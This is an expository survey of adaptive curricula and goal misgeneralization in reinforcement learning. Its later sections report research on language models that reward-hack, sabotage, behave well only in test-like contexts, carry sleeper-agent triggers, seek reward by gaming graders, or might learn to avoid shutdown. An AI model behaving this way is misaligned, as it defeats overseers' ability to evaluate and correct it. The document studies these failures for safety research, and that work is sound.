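One adaptive training method scores a level's learnability as p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate on that level. The score is 0.25 at p = 0.5, 0.09 at p = 0.9, and 0 if the agent always or never succeeds. The method regularly tests the agent on thousands of random levels, keeps those with the highest learnability, and mixes them with new random ones during training. These tests take extra computation, so in single-robot navigation the method received fewer training updates to match ACCEL's computing time. All methods then had similar average success on random levels, but the learnability-based method did better on each agent's worst levels, so an average score can hide the benefit of adaptive training.

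The new score doesn't solve the T-maze problem. An agent that guesses at random succeeds half the time wherever the goal is, so the T-maze gets the highest possible learnability score. A success rate of one half can mean that the agent is still learning or that it can only guess. The score also applies only to tasks with a clear success or failure.

### Learning an unseen task while doing it

The network that controlled the robot hand had a memory, so it could adapt to a new environment while its parameters stayed fixed. Akkaya and colleagues tested this in 10,000 simulated trials in which the hand repeatedly flipped the cube. The first flip was the slowest, and later ones took about 4 seconds, roughly 1.6 seconds less than the first. When the researchers erased the network's memory partway through a trial, the flips became slower and then sped up again. When they disabled a random joint,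 failures rose sharply and then gradually declined.

They also trained a small network to predict properties of the environment from this memory. At the start of a trial, it predicted whether the cube was larger or smaller than average no better than chance, but after the hand had manipulated the cube for a few seconds, the predictions were over 80% accurate. Akkaya and colleagues think the network controlling the hand learned to adapt because the training distribution was too broad for it to memorise a solution for each environment. If so, an equally broad fixed distribution might have the same effect, as long fixed task lists did for the regression transformers.

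The robot experiments varied the physics but kept the task the same. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021), from DeepMind, varied the tasks too. It introduced XLand, a simulated 3D space in which a program generates the worlds and the multiplayer games that agents play in them. DeepMind trained several generations of agents, each learning partly by copying the best agent of the previous generation. The final agents failed completely on only a small percentage of held-out tasks, and people couldn't do those either.

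*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) tested a later DeepMind agent, AdA, on 30 human-written tasks that were not in its training. AdA could attempt each task several times, and on over 80% of the tasks its score rose with more attempts. On most tasks it improved at least as quickly as human players, especially over the first few attempts.

The AdA result shows fast learning of a new task but not recovery from a change in the rules, because the rules of each task stayed the same from one attempt to the next. Run and Ding argue that researchers should measure such recovery separately, because good scores on held-out tasks don't guarantee it. The experiment with the disabled joint is one such test. The hand recovered only partly, and never did quite as well as when the joint had been disabled from the start.

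### Language models that choose or write their own tasks

Reinforcement learning for language models has a similar problem with tasks that are too easy or too hard. In a common method, the model answers each question several times, and training reinforces the answers that score above the average for that question. If all the answers get the same score, the model learns nothing from that question. With eight attempts, the chance of this is less than 1% if the model is right half the time, but 66% if it is right 95% of the time. A fixed set of questions therefore becomes less useful as the model improves.

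DAPO, a method that ByteDance and Tsinghua University published in 2025, skips questions that the model gets right every time or wrong every time and draws others instead. In *Learning to Reason at the Frontier of Learnability* (2025), Thomas Foster and Jakob Foerster used the p(1 − p) score to choose mathematics questions. This improved training compared with sampling uniformly from the same questions, although scoring takes extra computation.

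Both methods choose from a fixed set of questions, whereas in self-play the model, or another model learning alongside it, writes the tasks. Andrew Zhao and colleagues' Absolute Zero (2025) trains one model both to write short programming puzzles and to solve them, and checks the answers by running the code. If the model solves a puzzle with probability p, its reward for writing that puzzle is 1 − p, or 0 if it never solves it. The reward is highest for puzzles that are very hard but not impossible.

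R-Zero (2025), by Chengsong Huang and colleagues, trains one model to write questions and another, the solver, to answer them. The question-writing model gets the highest reward when half of the solver's answers to a question match the solver's most common answer. R-Zero has no outside check on the answers, so it uses the most common one as the training label. As the adaptive curriculum made the questions harder, these labels were wrong more often.

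Absolute Zero's models did better on average in mathematics and coding than earlier models trained on tens of thousands of questions that people had selected. But the tasks, their number and the training methods all differed, so the comparison doesn't show what adaptation adds at equal compute. A better test would be to save all the tasks from one self-play run, shuffle them and train a fresh copy of the original model on them for the same number of steps. *Beyond Random Sampling* did this with its curriculum data. If the fresh copy did as well, the benefit would come from the tasks and not from adapting them to the learner.

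### Open-endedness and the limits of a fixed range

Edward Hughes and colleagues, in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024), define open-endedness by novelty and learnability. An observer watches the items a system produces, such as levels or designs, and tries to predict later ones from earlier ones. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's expected error about item T after seeing the first t items. The system is open-ended for that observer if both of these conditions hold:

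- Novelty: for any t and any later item T, there is an even later item T′ that is harder to predict, so ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T).
- Learnability: seeing more items makes any given later item easier to predict, so ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T) whenever t < t′ < T.

Random noise is not learnable, because earlier noise doesn't help predict later noise. A shuffled set of 200 levels stops being novel once the observer knows all of them.

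By this definition, a generator with a fixed range can be open-ended only for a limited time. POET's obstacles have maximum sizes, and *Enhanced POET* (2020) lists this limited domain and the lack of a general measure of open-ended progress among the original system's weaknesses. Automatic domain randomization can widen the range for gravity, but it can't add a setting that nobody programmed. One objection is therefore that such a generator is only a larger fixed distribution whose levels arrive in a particular order.

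The objection is right about what the training covers. In one experiment, Parker-Holder and colleagues trained walkers on courses that never included stairs. Those trained with ACCEL then solved 73% of test courses with rough ground, 61% of those with gaps and 44% of those with stumps, but only 12% of those with stairs. The guarantee about worst-case regret likewise applies only to levels that the generator can produce.

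Within a fixed range, however, the order of training can determine how much an agent learns. The agents trained directly on POET's hard courses never solved them, and the robot hand learned much faster when its ranges widened gradually. A generator also determines which parts of the range the agent practises most, which can affect both its skill and the goal it learns.

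## How a fixed distribution can leave the goal undetermined

An agent's training levels can teach it every skill it needs without settling what it should use those skills for. The standard demonstration uses CoinRun, a video game with randomly generated levels. The agent starts at the left of each level, must get past monsters and other obstacles, and is rewarded for reaching a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right end, then tested it with the coin in random places. The agent still got past the obstacles, but it usually ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level.

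An average score can hide this because the coin often lies in the agent's path, so the agent can collect it without seeking it. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper named after the game, reports that a standard agent collected the moved coin in 59% of levels, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent. Even that small difference may exist only because the standard agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

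In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues found another case in an agent that other researchers had built to study learning by imitation. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed between episodes, with a reward for each correct sphere and a penalty for each wrong one. In training it could watch an expert partner visit the spheres in the right order, and it learned to follow the partner. When Shah and colleagues replaced the expert with a partner that always used a wrong order, the agent kept following and collecting penalties, even though its inputs included the rewards it had just received.

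When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, the agent got stuck near the top of the map. This was a loss of competence, and it did less harm than following the wrong partner, which led to a large negative score. An agent that does nothing usually scores 0 or 1 in this task.

Langosco and colleagues give a formal test to distinguish the two failures. It compares two explanations of an agent's path. In the first, the agent is pursuing some reward function, and in the second, it is following a fixed rule with no goal. If the path is more probable under the first explanation and the agent still gets little of the intended reward, the failure counts as goal misgeneralization. In a small grid world, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent walking to the goal's old location was pursuing a goal, and 0.07 for an agent that got stuck when its starting point moved.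 Shah and colleagues add the condition that the agent must still be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new situation. Their definition depends only on what the agent does and can do, so the network doesn't have to represent a goal explicitly.

### Why a correct reward doesn't settle the goal

The reward in CoinRun was correct in every training level, since the agent received it only for reaching the coin. But a reward affects training only through the levels that the agent plays. Suppose one agent heads for the coin and another for the right-hand wall. In every training level they take the same path and receive the same 10 points, so the feedback never favours one over the other, and adding more levels of the same kind wouldn't change that.

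The goal the agent learns then depends on inductive bias. Langosco and colleagues expect training to favour a proxy goal that relies on simpler features than the intended goal, or that the agent achieves more often. In their Keys and Chests game, the agent received a reward only for opening chests, and opening each chest used up a key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. On test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest.

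Sometimes the training data don't even favour a particular answer. In another experiment, the researchers trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time. This is a failure only if the developer cared about the line's shape, and nothing in the training levels indicated that.

A single training run can even produce two proxies. The CoinRun agent had one part that chose actions and another that predicted future reward. The predicted reward was highest near the end wall, whether or not the coin was there. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the agent walked through it in all 114 episodes in which it reached the wall, even though the predicted reward was highest just before it. Apparently, the part that chose actions had learned to move right, while the other had learned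 to predict reward at the wall.

### How much variety is enough

Changing a few training levels can be enough to correct the goal. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, the agent went for the coin much more reliably in the test. *Goal Misgeneralization* also reports a version of CoinRun in which the coin could be anywhere in the rightmost 20% of a training level, and that agent learned to find coins anywhere in a level. But in a maze where the agent had to find cheese, Langosco and colleagues had to vary the cheese's position over quite a large region around one corner before the agent stopped using location as a proxy.

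The length of training episodes can matter too. In a grid world designed by Shah and colleagues, an agent collected apples for reward and lost points when monsters caught it. It could also pick up shields, which were useful only while there were monsters. Monsters were almost always present during the first 25 steps, so an agent trained on 25-step episodes learned to value shields highly. In 200-step episodes, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. An agent trained on 100-step episodes had practised without monsters and behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200-step episodes.

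The same problem can arise within a prompt. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten examples of a dialogue in which the model asks for the values of unknown variables and then evaluates an expression. Every example had exactly two unknowns. The model handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly, but when given 6 + 2, it first asked for the value of 6.

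### Two training objectives

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, worked out how rare the levels that distinguish the intended goal from a proxy can be before training stops correcting the agent's goal. They call a level non-distinguishing if every policy (a rule for choosing actions) that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended one. A level is C-distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy falls more than C short of the best achievable return on the intended goal. For example, if the proxy is "go to the top-left corner" and the intended goal is "go to the cheese", a maze with the cheese in that corner is non-distinguishing, and most mazes with the cheese elsewhere are distinguishing.

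The paper compares two objectives. The first is to maximise the average return over a fixed distribution of levels, as in domain randomization. The second is minimax expected regret, the worst-case objective behind regret-based generators. Real training never finds an exact optimum, so the paper accepts any policy within a tolerance ε of the objective's best value.

Suppose that a share α of training levels and a share β of deployment levels are C-distinguishing, that all other levels are non-distinguishing, and that returns are scaled between 0 and 1. By the first theorem, if α ≤ ε, some policy is acceptable on the training distribution but maximizes the proxy return at deployment and loses more than βC of the intended return there.

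Suppose 1% of the training levels are distinguishing and the tolerance ε is 0.02. A policy that always pursues the proxy loses nothing in the other 99% of levels and at most 1 in each distinguishing level. Its average loss is therefore at most 0.01, which is below ε. If 95% of the levels at deployment are distinguishing, and pursuing the proxy loses at least 0.8 in each, the average loss there is at least 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76.

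| Source of levels | Share that distinguish the goals | Average loss from pursuing the proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed training distribution | 1% | 0.008 to 0.01 |
| Deployment | 95% | 0.76 to 0.95 |
| Generator that maximises regret | 100% | 0.8 to 1 |

The theorem shows only that training could accept such a policy. Training could also accept a policy that pursues the intended goal everywhere, and inductive bias determines which one it finds. In this example, the proxy policy loses at least 0.008 in training, so a developer could exclude it by optimising to within 0.005. Raising the share of distinguishing levels above 2.5% would also exclude it, with the tolerance still at 0.02.

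The second theorem concerns minimax regret. If the agent can see the whole level, a single policy can in principle be optimal in every level, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is 0. A generator that maximises regret would give the proxy policy only distinguishing levels, where the policy's regret is at least 0.8, far above the tolerance. Any policy within the tolerance has an average regret of at most 0.02 on every mixture of the levels, including the one at deployment. This guarantee holds however rare the distinguishing levels were at first, and even if nobody knows what the proxy is.

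### What happened in training

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested both objectives in three maze games. They varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison, and then tested the agents on distinguishing levels. With a fixed distribution, the agents learned the intended goal only above a certain share:

| Game | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Share needed with a fixed distribution |
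|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top-left corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys | About 10% |

Below these shares, the agents still did well on non-distinguishing levels and at achieving the proxy, so they had not lost their skill. The thresholds also show that the 2% that worked in CoinRun isn't a general rule. Much longer training made the fixed distribution slightly more reliable in Cheese on a Dish, as the first theorem would suggest if longer training brings the policy closer to the optimum.

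For the regret-based objective, the researchers used prioritized level replay and ACCEL, which edits high-regret levels. Each method used either estimated regret or exact regret, which a program calculated by solving the maze. In Cheese in the Corner, every version led to the intended goal when 1% of the levels were distinguishing, and some did so at lower shares. ACCEL with exact regret led to it in all three games at every positive share tested, including one level in 100,000.

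ACCEL did worse than the fixed distribution in Keys and Chests when it used estimated regret. The estimate relied on the agent's best past return in each level, so it could be too low in levels where the agent had never done well. The distinguishing levels had only 3 chests and 10 keys, so the agent was unlikely to get a high return by chance, and their estimated regret could stay too low for the generator to choose them.

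In the successful runs, the generator found distinguishing levels and used them far more often than random sampling would have. A fixed distribution with enough of these levels also worked, which suggests that the benefit came from their larger share rather than from changing the distribution. But to build that fixed distribution, a developer has to know which proxy to rule out. An adaptive generator can find the distinguishing levels without that knowledge if it measures regret well.

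### When the guarantee fails

The second theorem covers only levels that the generator can produce. Prioritized replay can't repeat a distinguishing level that was never generated, and in the main experiments ACCEL's edits never turned a non-distinguishing level into a distinguishing one. In experiments that allowed such edits, ACCEL could prevent goal misgeneralization even if none of the original levels were distinguishing.

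The reward also has to be right in those levels. Suppose the delivery robot's developer tested the reward program only in buildings where the post room had the red door, and the program actually rewards taking the parcel through any red door. In a building with a red storeroom door, the robot would receive full reward for delivering to the storeroom. Its measured regret would be zero, and training would reinforce the wrong goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that developers are especially likely to get the reward wrong in such unusual cases.

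The guarantee is also weaker if the agent can't see everything that matters, because the worst-case regret then can't reach zero. For example, if the training set included the T-shaped mazes in which the agent has to guess, a policy could ignore the goal in every ordinary maze without exceeding the minimum worst-case regret. Ruling this out would require an objective like the one behind ReMiDi.

A generator that minimises the agent's return doesn't provide the same protection. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that goal misgeneralization is still possible under that objective when even the best policy would get a low return in some levels, such as mazes where the goal is walled in.

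### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

If developers can't produce levels that distinguish between possible goals before release, they could have the agent ask for help in unfamiliar situations. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested this in CoinRun in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*. Their agent had trained only on levels with the coin at the right-hand end. Whenever it asked for help, a supervisor agent trained with coins in random places chose the action.

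In one set of tests, the agent asked for help when its action probabilities showed uncertainty. This improved its score even when it asked very rarely. However, it asked mostly after it had reached the right-hand wall and found no coin, and seldom when it came across the coin on the way. It had already made the mistake by then, so asking this late may not help outside a game, where some mistakes can't be undone.

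Asking the supervisor for help at random moments worked better than asking when the agent was uncertain. It also worked about as well as asking when a program detected unusual observations, probably because random requests often came early enough for the supervisor to guide the agent to the coin.

To see how well an agent could do, Trinh and colleagues trained two programs on the test levels themselves to decide when to ask for help. One used the game's images and asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The other used only the first agent's internal activity, and it asked less often with the coin present (6.1%) than without it (13.4%). It had learned to ask near ledges, where many of the coins were. Both programs greatly outperformed the other methods, but they were trained on the test levels, so they show what is possible rather than provide a practical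 remedy.

The second program's behaviour suggests that the agent's internal activity contained little or no information about the coin. This fits Langosco and colleagues' finding that the coin made no noticeable difference to their agent's reward predictions. If training on a fixed distribution never requires an agent to detect the coin, the agent may be unable to detect that the coin is in an unusual place. Something outside the agent, such as a separate monitor that analyses the images, would then have to trigger any request for help.

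### Proxy goals as a stage of learning

An agent can also pursue a proxy for a while before it learns the intended goal. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, studied a simplified version of Cheese in the Corner, an open grid of 11 by 11 cells with no inner walls. In a typical setting, the cheese had a random location in 60% of episodes and was in the top-left corner in the rest. The agents usually went through three stages:

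- They moved up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese was.
- They headed for the top-left corner, passing through the cheese if it lay on a shortest path.
- They went straight to the cheese.

Each stage lasted a long time, and the change to the next was quite sudden. An agent whose training stopped in the second stage would seem to show goal misgeneralization, even though the cheese was in a random place in most of its training episodes.

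Elliott and colleagues explain the stages by the same trade-off that Carroll and colleagues used for regression, with regret in place of loss. After n episodes, an idealised Bayesian learner prefers the simpler policy as long as

Δλ > ΔG · n / log n

where Δλ is the extra complexity of the better policy and ΔG is the extra regret of the simpler one. The measured complexity of the agents rose as the theory predicts, averaging about 28 in the first stage, 126 in the second and 329 in the third.

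The formula also suggests why rare distinguishing levels are a problem. Suppose the cheese-seeking policy has an extra complexity of 200, and heading for the corner loses 0.5 on average when the cheese is elsewhere. If the cheese is elsewhere in 60% of episodes, ΔG is 0.3 and the learner switches to seeking the cheese after about 5,800 episodes. If it is elsewhere in only 1%, ΔG is 0.005 and the switch takes about 530,000 episodes. These numbers are only illustrative, because nobody has established exactly how the idealised learner relates to gradient descent.

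A few starting positions can strongly affect whether an agent leaves the corner-seeking stage. In the companion paper *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) removed about 20 of the 14,520 possible starting positions. In these positions, the cheese was right next to the top-left corner, and the agent started along the wall on the other side of the corner. The share of runs that reached the cheese-seeking stage fell from 91.4% to 67.0%. Removing the mirror-image positions near the opposite corner made no significant difference (89.0%). One possible reason the top-left positions matter is that a corner-seeking agent ends up one step from the cheese, so a stray move is enough to find it.

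### When the goal changes during training

In each experiment so far, the intended goal stayed the same throughout. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to find one object in a maze and then trained them to find a different one. The objects differed in shape and colour. The researchers then offered the agents pairs of objects and recorded which object the agents reached first.

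The agents' choices were fairly consistent. For about 90% of held-out pairs of objects, a model that gave each object a single score correctly predicted which one an agent would choose more often. Agents also kept some preference for features of their first goal after training on a second. If the two goals shared a feature, training on the second strengthened the preference for that feature but weakened learning of the new one.

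Brown and Young explain this with a model in which an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. Training on an object raises the values of its features until the total reaches a target. Suppose the target is 2, every feature starts at 0 and all are equally easy to learn. Training on a red cross gives red and cross a value of 1 each. A red ring is then already worth 1, so training on it adds only 0.5 each to red and ring. Reversing the stages, or mixing them, gives different values:

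| Training | Red | Cross | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross, then red ring | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Red ring, then red cross | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both shuffled together | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

All three agents would have learned to find both objects. But given a choice between a blue cross and a blue ring, the first would choose the cross more often, the second would choose the ring more often, and the third would have no preference. The order of training can therefore affect which goal an agent pursues in a new situation, even when the training data are the same overall.

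In the real agents, however, order explained only a small part of the differences in preferences. A version of the model that ignored order predicted the agents' choices almost as well as the full model. The features the agents were most sensitive to also mattered. Shape generally influenced them more than colour, but Langosco and colleagues' maze agent chose colour over shape. This bias therefore seems to depend on the details of the task too. Brown and Young used one type of network, one training run for each agent and at most two stages, so the effect of order could be larger or smaller in longer sequences.

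## How varied and staged reinforcement learning shapes a language model's motives

Brown and Young's agents learned to find one object and then another, and the order had only a small effect on their later preferences. A language model's later training combines objectives that differ much more. One stage may reward code that passes its tests, while another trains the model to reproduce careful, honest answers. One simple guess is that the model ends up optimising the weighted sum of all these objectives, and another is that only the latest objective matters.

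The one-number model with the alternating target fits the first guess when the blocks are short and the second when they are long. But a language model has more than one number to adjust, so it can also store several behaviours and detect when training rewards each one, or find one behaviour that suits every objective.

A model's motives here are internal features that sit between its input and its choice of words and affect its behaviour in many situations. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* uses "motivations" in this sense, without claiming that models feel desires.

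### Three possible outcomes

*Optimisation over non-stationary distributions creates weirder minds* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, rejects both guesses. It proposes that the outcome depends on how easily the model can tell its training regimes apart and how much structure the regimes can share. A regime is an objective and the data that go with it.

| | Regimes easy to tell apart | Regimes hard to tell apart |
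|---|---|---|
| Much shared structure | One general disposition | One general disposition |
| Little shared structure | Conditional policy | Continual overwriting |

Suppose a model trains alternately on writing code and explaining medical results. Checking a claim before stating it helps with both, so training can build a general disposition to check claims. If the coding tasks reward terse answers and the medical tasks reward long, friendly ones, the model can learn a conditional policy, in which it recognises the type of request and switches style. If training rewards terse answers to a request in one stage and long answers to the same request in the next, with no cue to tell the stages apart, each stage partly overwrites what the model learned in the previous one.

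Conditional policies are a problem for safety testing because a model could behave well whenever a test resembles one of its training regimes and badly in another regime, without any plan to deceive the testers. A general disposition isn't necessarily safe either. According to the essay, gathering resources and avoiding shutdown would probably help in many reinforcement learning environments, so a disposition that works in all of them might include both.

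The essay contains no experiments, but earlier experiments are relevant to parts of its proposal. In the comments, a researcher who worked on the drifting regression tasks points out that when transformers kept re-memorising their task list, this resembled continual overwriting, while learning ridge regression resembled acquiring a general disposition. Ku and colleagues varied cue reliability, which is close to how easily a model can tell regimes apart. Their transformer followed the cues when the cues were reliable and the tasks were volatile. Neither study varied how much structure the tasks shared, so neither tests the whole proposal.

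### Problems with the categories

A commenter objected that the categories overlap, because a conditional policy is also a single structure that works everywhere. For example, the small model that predicts v·c from a cue c learns v = 1, which is one rule that holds in every block but could equally be described as two answers and a switch. The essay's reply concedes much of this, treating all three outcomes as general strategies in some sense, with conditional policies depending on features of the environment and overwriting depending on the time.

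The difference may still matter for what a model can report about itself. A sleeper agent is a model that misbehaves only when its input contains a trigger. The essay's reply suggests asking such a model, with no trigger present, whether it is a sleeper agent, and examining its internal activity to see what it "believes". If the model represents its own trigger, describing it as two separate policies is incomplete.

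Another objection is that training may never give the model a reason to learn to switch between behaviours. If regime A ends before regime B begins, the behaviour that the current regime rewards is always the right one, so no update favours telling the regimes apart. The model should learn to switch only if the regimes overlap or keep alternating. The reply is that the essay was about laboratories that alternate between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The K2-Horizon team instead trained five specialists separately and merged them, which gives a single model little practice at switching. Replay, which mixes earlier training data into later training to reduce forgetting, does provide overlap, so it could also help the model learn a conditional policy.

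Commenters also raised the speed of switching between regimes. When each regime lasts longer, the model has more time to overwrite what it learned before, even if the regimes are just as similar and easy to recognise. The essay now counts fast switching as part of the pressure to share structure. This makes the proposal harder to test, because one of its two factors now depends on both the tasks and how quickly training switches between them.

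### Inoculation prompting

The essay's main practical example is inoculation prompting, in which developers ask, in the training prompts, for behaviour they don't want the model to adopt in general. Reinforcement learning on coding tasks often rewards cheating, known as reward hacking, such as writing code that recognises the test cases and returns the expected answers. This conflicts with the helpful behaviour the model learned from demonstrations, so the essay predicts that the model will split into a helpful assistant and a cheating programmer. If developers instead ask for code that passes the given tests and fails on other inputs, cheating counts as following instructions, and the same helpful disposition can fit both the demonstrations and the coding tasks.

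Experiments support the practice, though not necessarily this explanation. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Daniel Tan and colleagues (2025) trained a model on answers that were always in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts stated that the model always speaks Spanish, it later answered in English, but in capitals. Nevan Wichers and colleagues, in a 2025 paper with the same main title, found that an instruction protects better if it strongly produces the unwanted behaviour before training. This suggests a simpler mechanism, in which the instruction alone produces the behaviour, so training has little left to change in how the model acts without it.

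Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested the method with reinforcement learning in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025). Their models learned to cheat on coding tasks and then misbehaved in other ways, including sabotage. After safety training on ordinary chat prompts, the models behaved well in chat-like tests but not in agentic tasks, where the model acts through tools, as a model with a conditional policy would. The wider misbehaviour decreased when the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, or when they made the safety training more varied.

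However, *Conditional misalignment* (Jan Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports that common remedies can hide misbehaviour until something in the context triggers it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites that work as evidence that inoculation prompting can still generalise in undesirable ways. Under the essay's scheme, this may be because an instruction to cheat is a very clear cue, which makes the coding regime easier to recognise as well as easier to reconcile with being helpful. The model could then behave well in most conversations but badly whenever a prompt resembles the ones used in training. To find out, developers would have to test inoculated models on prompts that resemble the training prompts but don't ask for cheating.

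### Why variety might favour reward-seeking

Some dispositions are useful in nearly every training environment. One is reward-seeking, which means acting on beliefs about what the grader (the automated process that scores the model's answers) will reward, rather than on what the task requires or the user asks for. A trick for parsing one file format earns reward in a few environments, but working out what the grader will check can help in nearly all of them. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay on reward-seeking and related motives, gives one possible reason why training might favour a single goal that applies everywhere, which is that widely applicable patterns of reasoning get reinforced in more circumstances.

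In CoinRun, moving the coin in a few training levels was enough to correct the agent's goal. But varied training can't separate reward-seeking from the intended goal while the grader is correct, because a reward-seeking model that predicts the grader accurately does exactly what the developer wants. It earns full reward in every environment, so a generator that searches for high-regret environments would find none. If the grader is wrong, the two motives lead to different behavior, but training then reinforces reward-seeking.

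But the argument also applies to general dispositions other than reward-seeking. Doing what the user asks is also useful in nearly every environment, and so is being good at arithmetic, as a commenter on a related essay pointed out. More variety should favour all of these over tricks that work in only a few environments. Whether it favours reward-seeking over following instructions depends on how often graders reward behaviour that departs from the instructions, and on how common each disposition was when reinforcement learning began.

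### The "Physics of RL" toy model

*Physics of RL* (2026), another forum essay, turns the argument into a small mathematical model. It sorts every attempt at a task into one of two kinds, with or without reasoning about reward. Its dynamics resemble the replicator equation from evolutionary biology. In that equation's simplest form, if p is the share of attempts with such reasoning, and S and L are the average rewards with and without it, then

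dp/dt = p(1 − p)(S − L)

The difference S − L is the skill gap. If it stays at 0.1, the odds in favour of reward-seeking grow by a factor of e^0.1 in each unit of training. Starting odds of 1 to 1,000 become even after about 69 units, and odds of 1 to a million after about 138.

In the toy model, the gap between reward-seeking and local skill changes because both improve with practice, up to the same maximum. Learnability is how fast a skill improves for a given amount of practice, and each approach gets more practice the more often the model uses it. In a single environment, reward-seeking can win if it starts ahead and local skill doesn't catch up in time. It can also win from an equal start if it improves much faster.

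The safety group Geodesic uses a similar model in *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* to illustrate what it calls rich-get-richer dynamics. A motive that is already common gets more practice, so it earns more reward and becomes more common still. The stages before reinforcement learning, from pretraining to fine-tuning on demonstrations, could therefore affect which motive dominates, even if they are never repeated.

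With many environments, transfer also matters. Transfer is how much practice in one environment improves performance in another. As an illustration, suppose that practice elsewhere is worth 10% as much as direct practice for reward-seeking, but only 1% as much for local skills. If the total amount of training is fixed and shared equally among N environments, progress in each one is proportional to

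(1 + (N − 1)c) / N

where c is 0.1 or 0.01.

| Environments | Progress in local skill | Progress in reward-seeking skill | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 11 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 1.8 |
| 101 | 0.020 | 0.109 | 5.5 |
| 1,001 | 0.011 | 0.101 | 9.2 |

Adding environments slows both kinds of learning, but it slows local skill far more. The toy model trains until learning stops, so the outcome depends on their relative speed. In its simulations, a model that was less likely to reason about reward at the start needed more environments before reward-seeking took over. The boundary was roughly a straight line when that starting likelihood and the number of environments were both plotted on logarithmic scales. The same pattern appeared when the environments varied in difficulty and in how similar they were to one another.

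These results follow from what the essay assumes. Reward-seeking has to give an advantage on average, and it must not transfer worse than local skills. The essay lists several further assumptions that it considers unrealistic or untested:

- Every attempt either reasons about reward or doesn't, with nothing in between.
- Both approaches can eventually earn the maximum reward.
- Improving at one approach doesn't help with the other. In reality, a reward-seeking model could probably use local skills too, which would make it easier for reward-seeking to win.
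- Transfer from different environments simply adds up.
- Training covers all the environments in parallel. Informal trials with environments of increasing difficulty led to the same qualitative conclusions.

The last of these suggests that variety drives the result and that order matters little, at least in this model. A commenter also noted that the model attaches no penalty to a skill. If reasoning about the grader only adds a step before using the same local skill, it takes up capacity without bringing any extra reward. A penalty on long reasoning would also discourage it.

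The essay proposes testing its toy model on small language models, where researchers can measure skill gaps and transfer, before applying it to a large training run. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a more general framework called Trait Selection Decomposition, which measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. The toy model contains two of these pressures. One is a direct reward advantage. The right-hand side of the replicator equation is the covariance between reward and the trait, so a trait spreads when attempts that show it receive more reward than the rest. The other pressure is transfer from other environments.

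Van der Weij and colleagues' framework predicts that, at fixed compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking. They verified the framework across several training pipelines and models. Whether this happens in a particular run depends on quantities that have to be measured in that run, including how well reward-seeking transfers compared with following instructions.

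### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model's written reasoning is an unreliable guide to whether it seeks reward. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), researchers at OpenAI describe a model whose reasoning about grading became very elaborate by the end of capabilities training. In some scenarios, they found it hard to tell whether the model thought it was in training or in an evaluation. Models can also act on beliefs about the grader without mentioning them, so Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, changed those beliefs and measured whether the model's behaviour changed.

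They did this by fine-tuning the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and style guides, that describe what its grader rewards. The documents never show a model acting on these preferences, so the model has no example to imitate. Stating the preferences in a prompt is simpler, but a capable model may recognise that it is being tested. In one transcript, GPT-5.5 read about a conflict between a grader and users, treated it as a test and sided with the users.

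Early versions of the method failed because one new belief affected others. For example, the researchers trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership and then taught it that EU law requires list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in Python. The model concluded that the leadership must want them too. The final method sets the parties against each other. One copy of the model learns that the grader G prefers a feature f and that another party D prefers the opposite, ¬f, while a second copy learns the reverse. If R is how often a copy's code contains f, the contrastive gap is

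Δ = logit R(G wants f, D wants ¬f) − logit R(G wants ¬f, D wants f)

where logit R = ln(R/(1 − R)). A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. Most of the features were matters of style with no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks. The opposing parties were users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a weak comparison, EU law.

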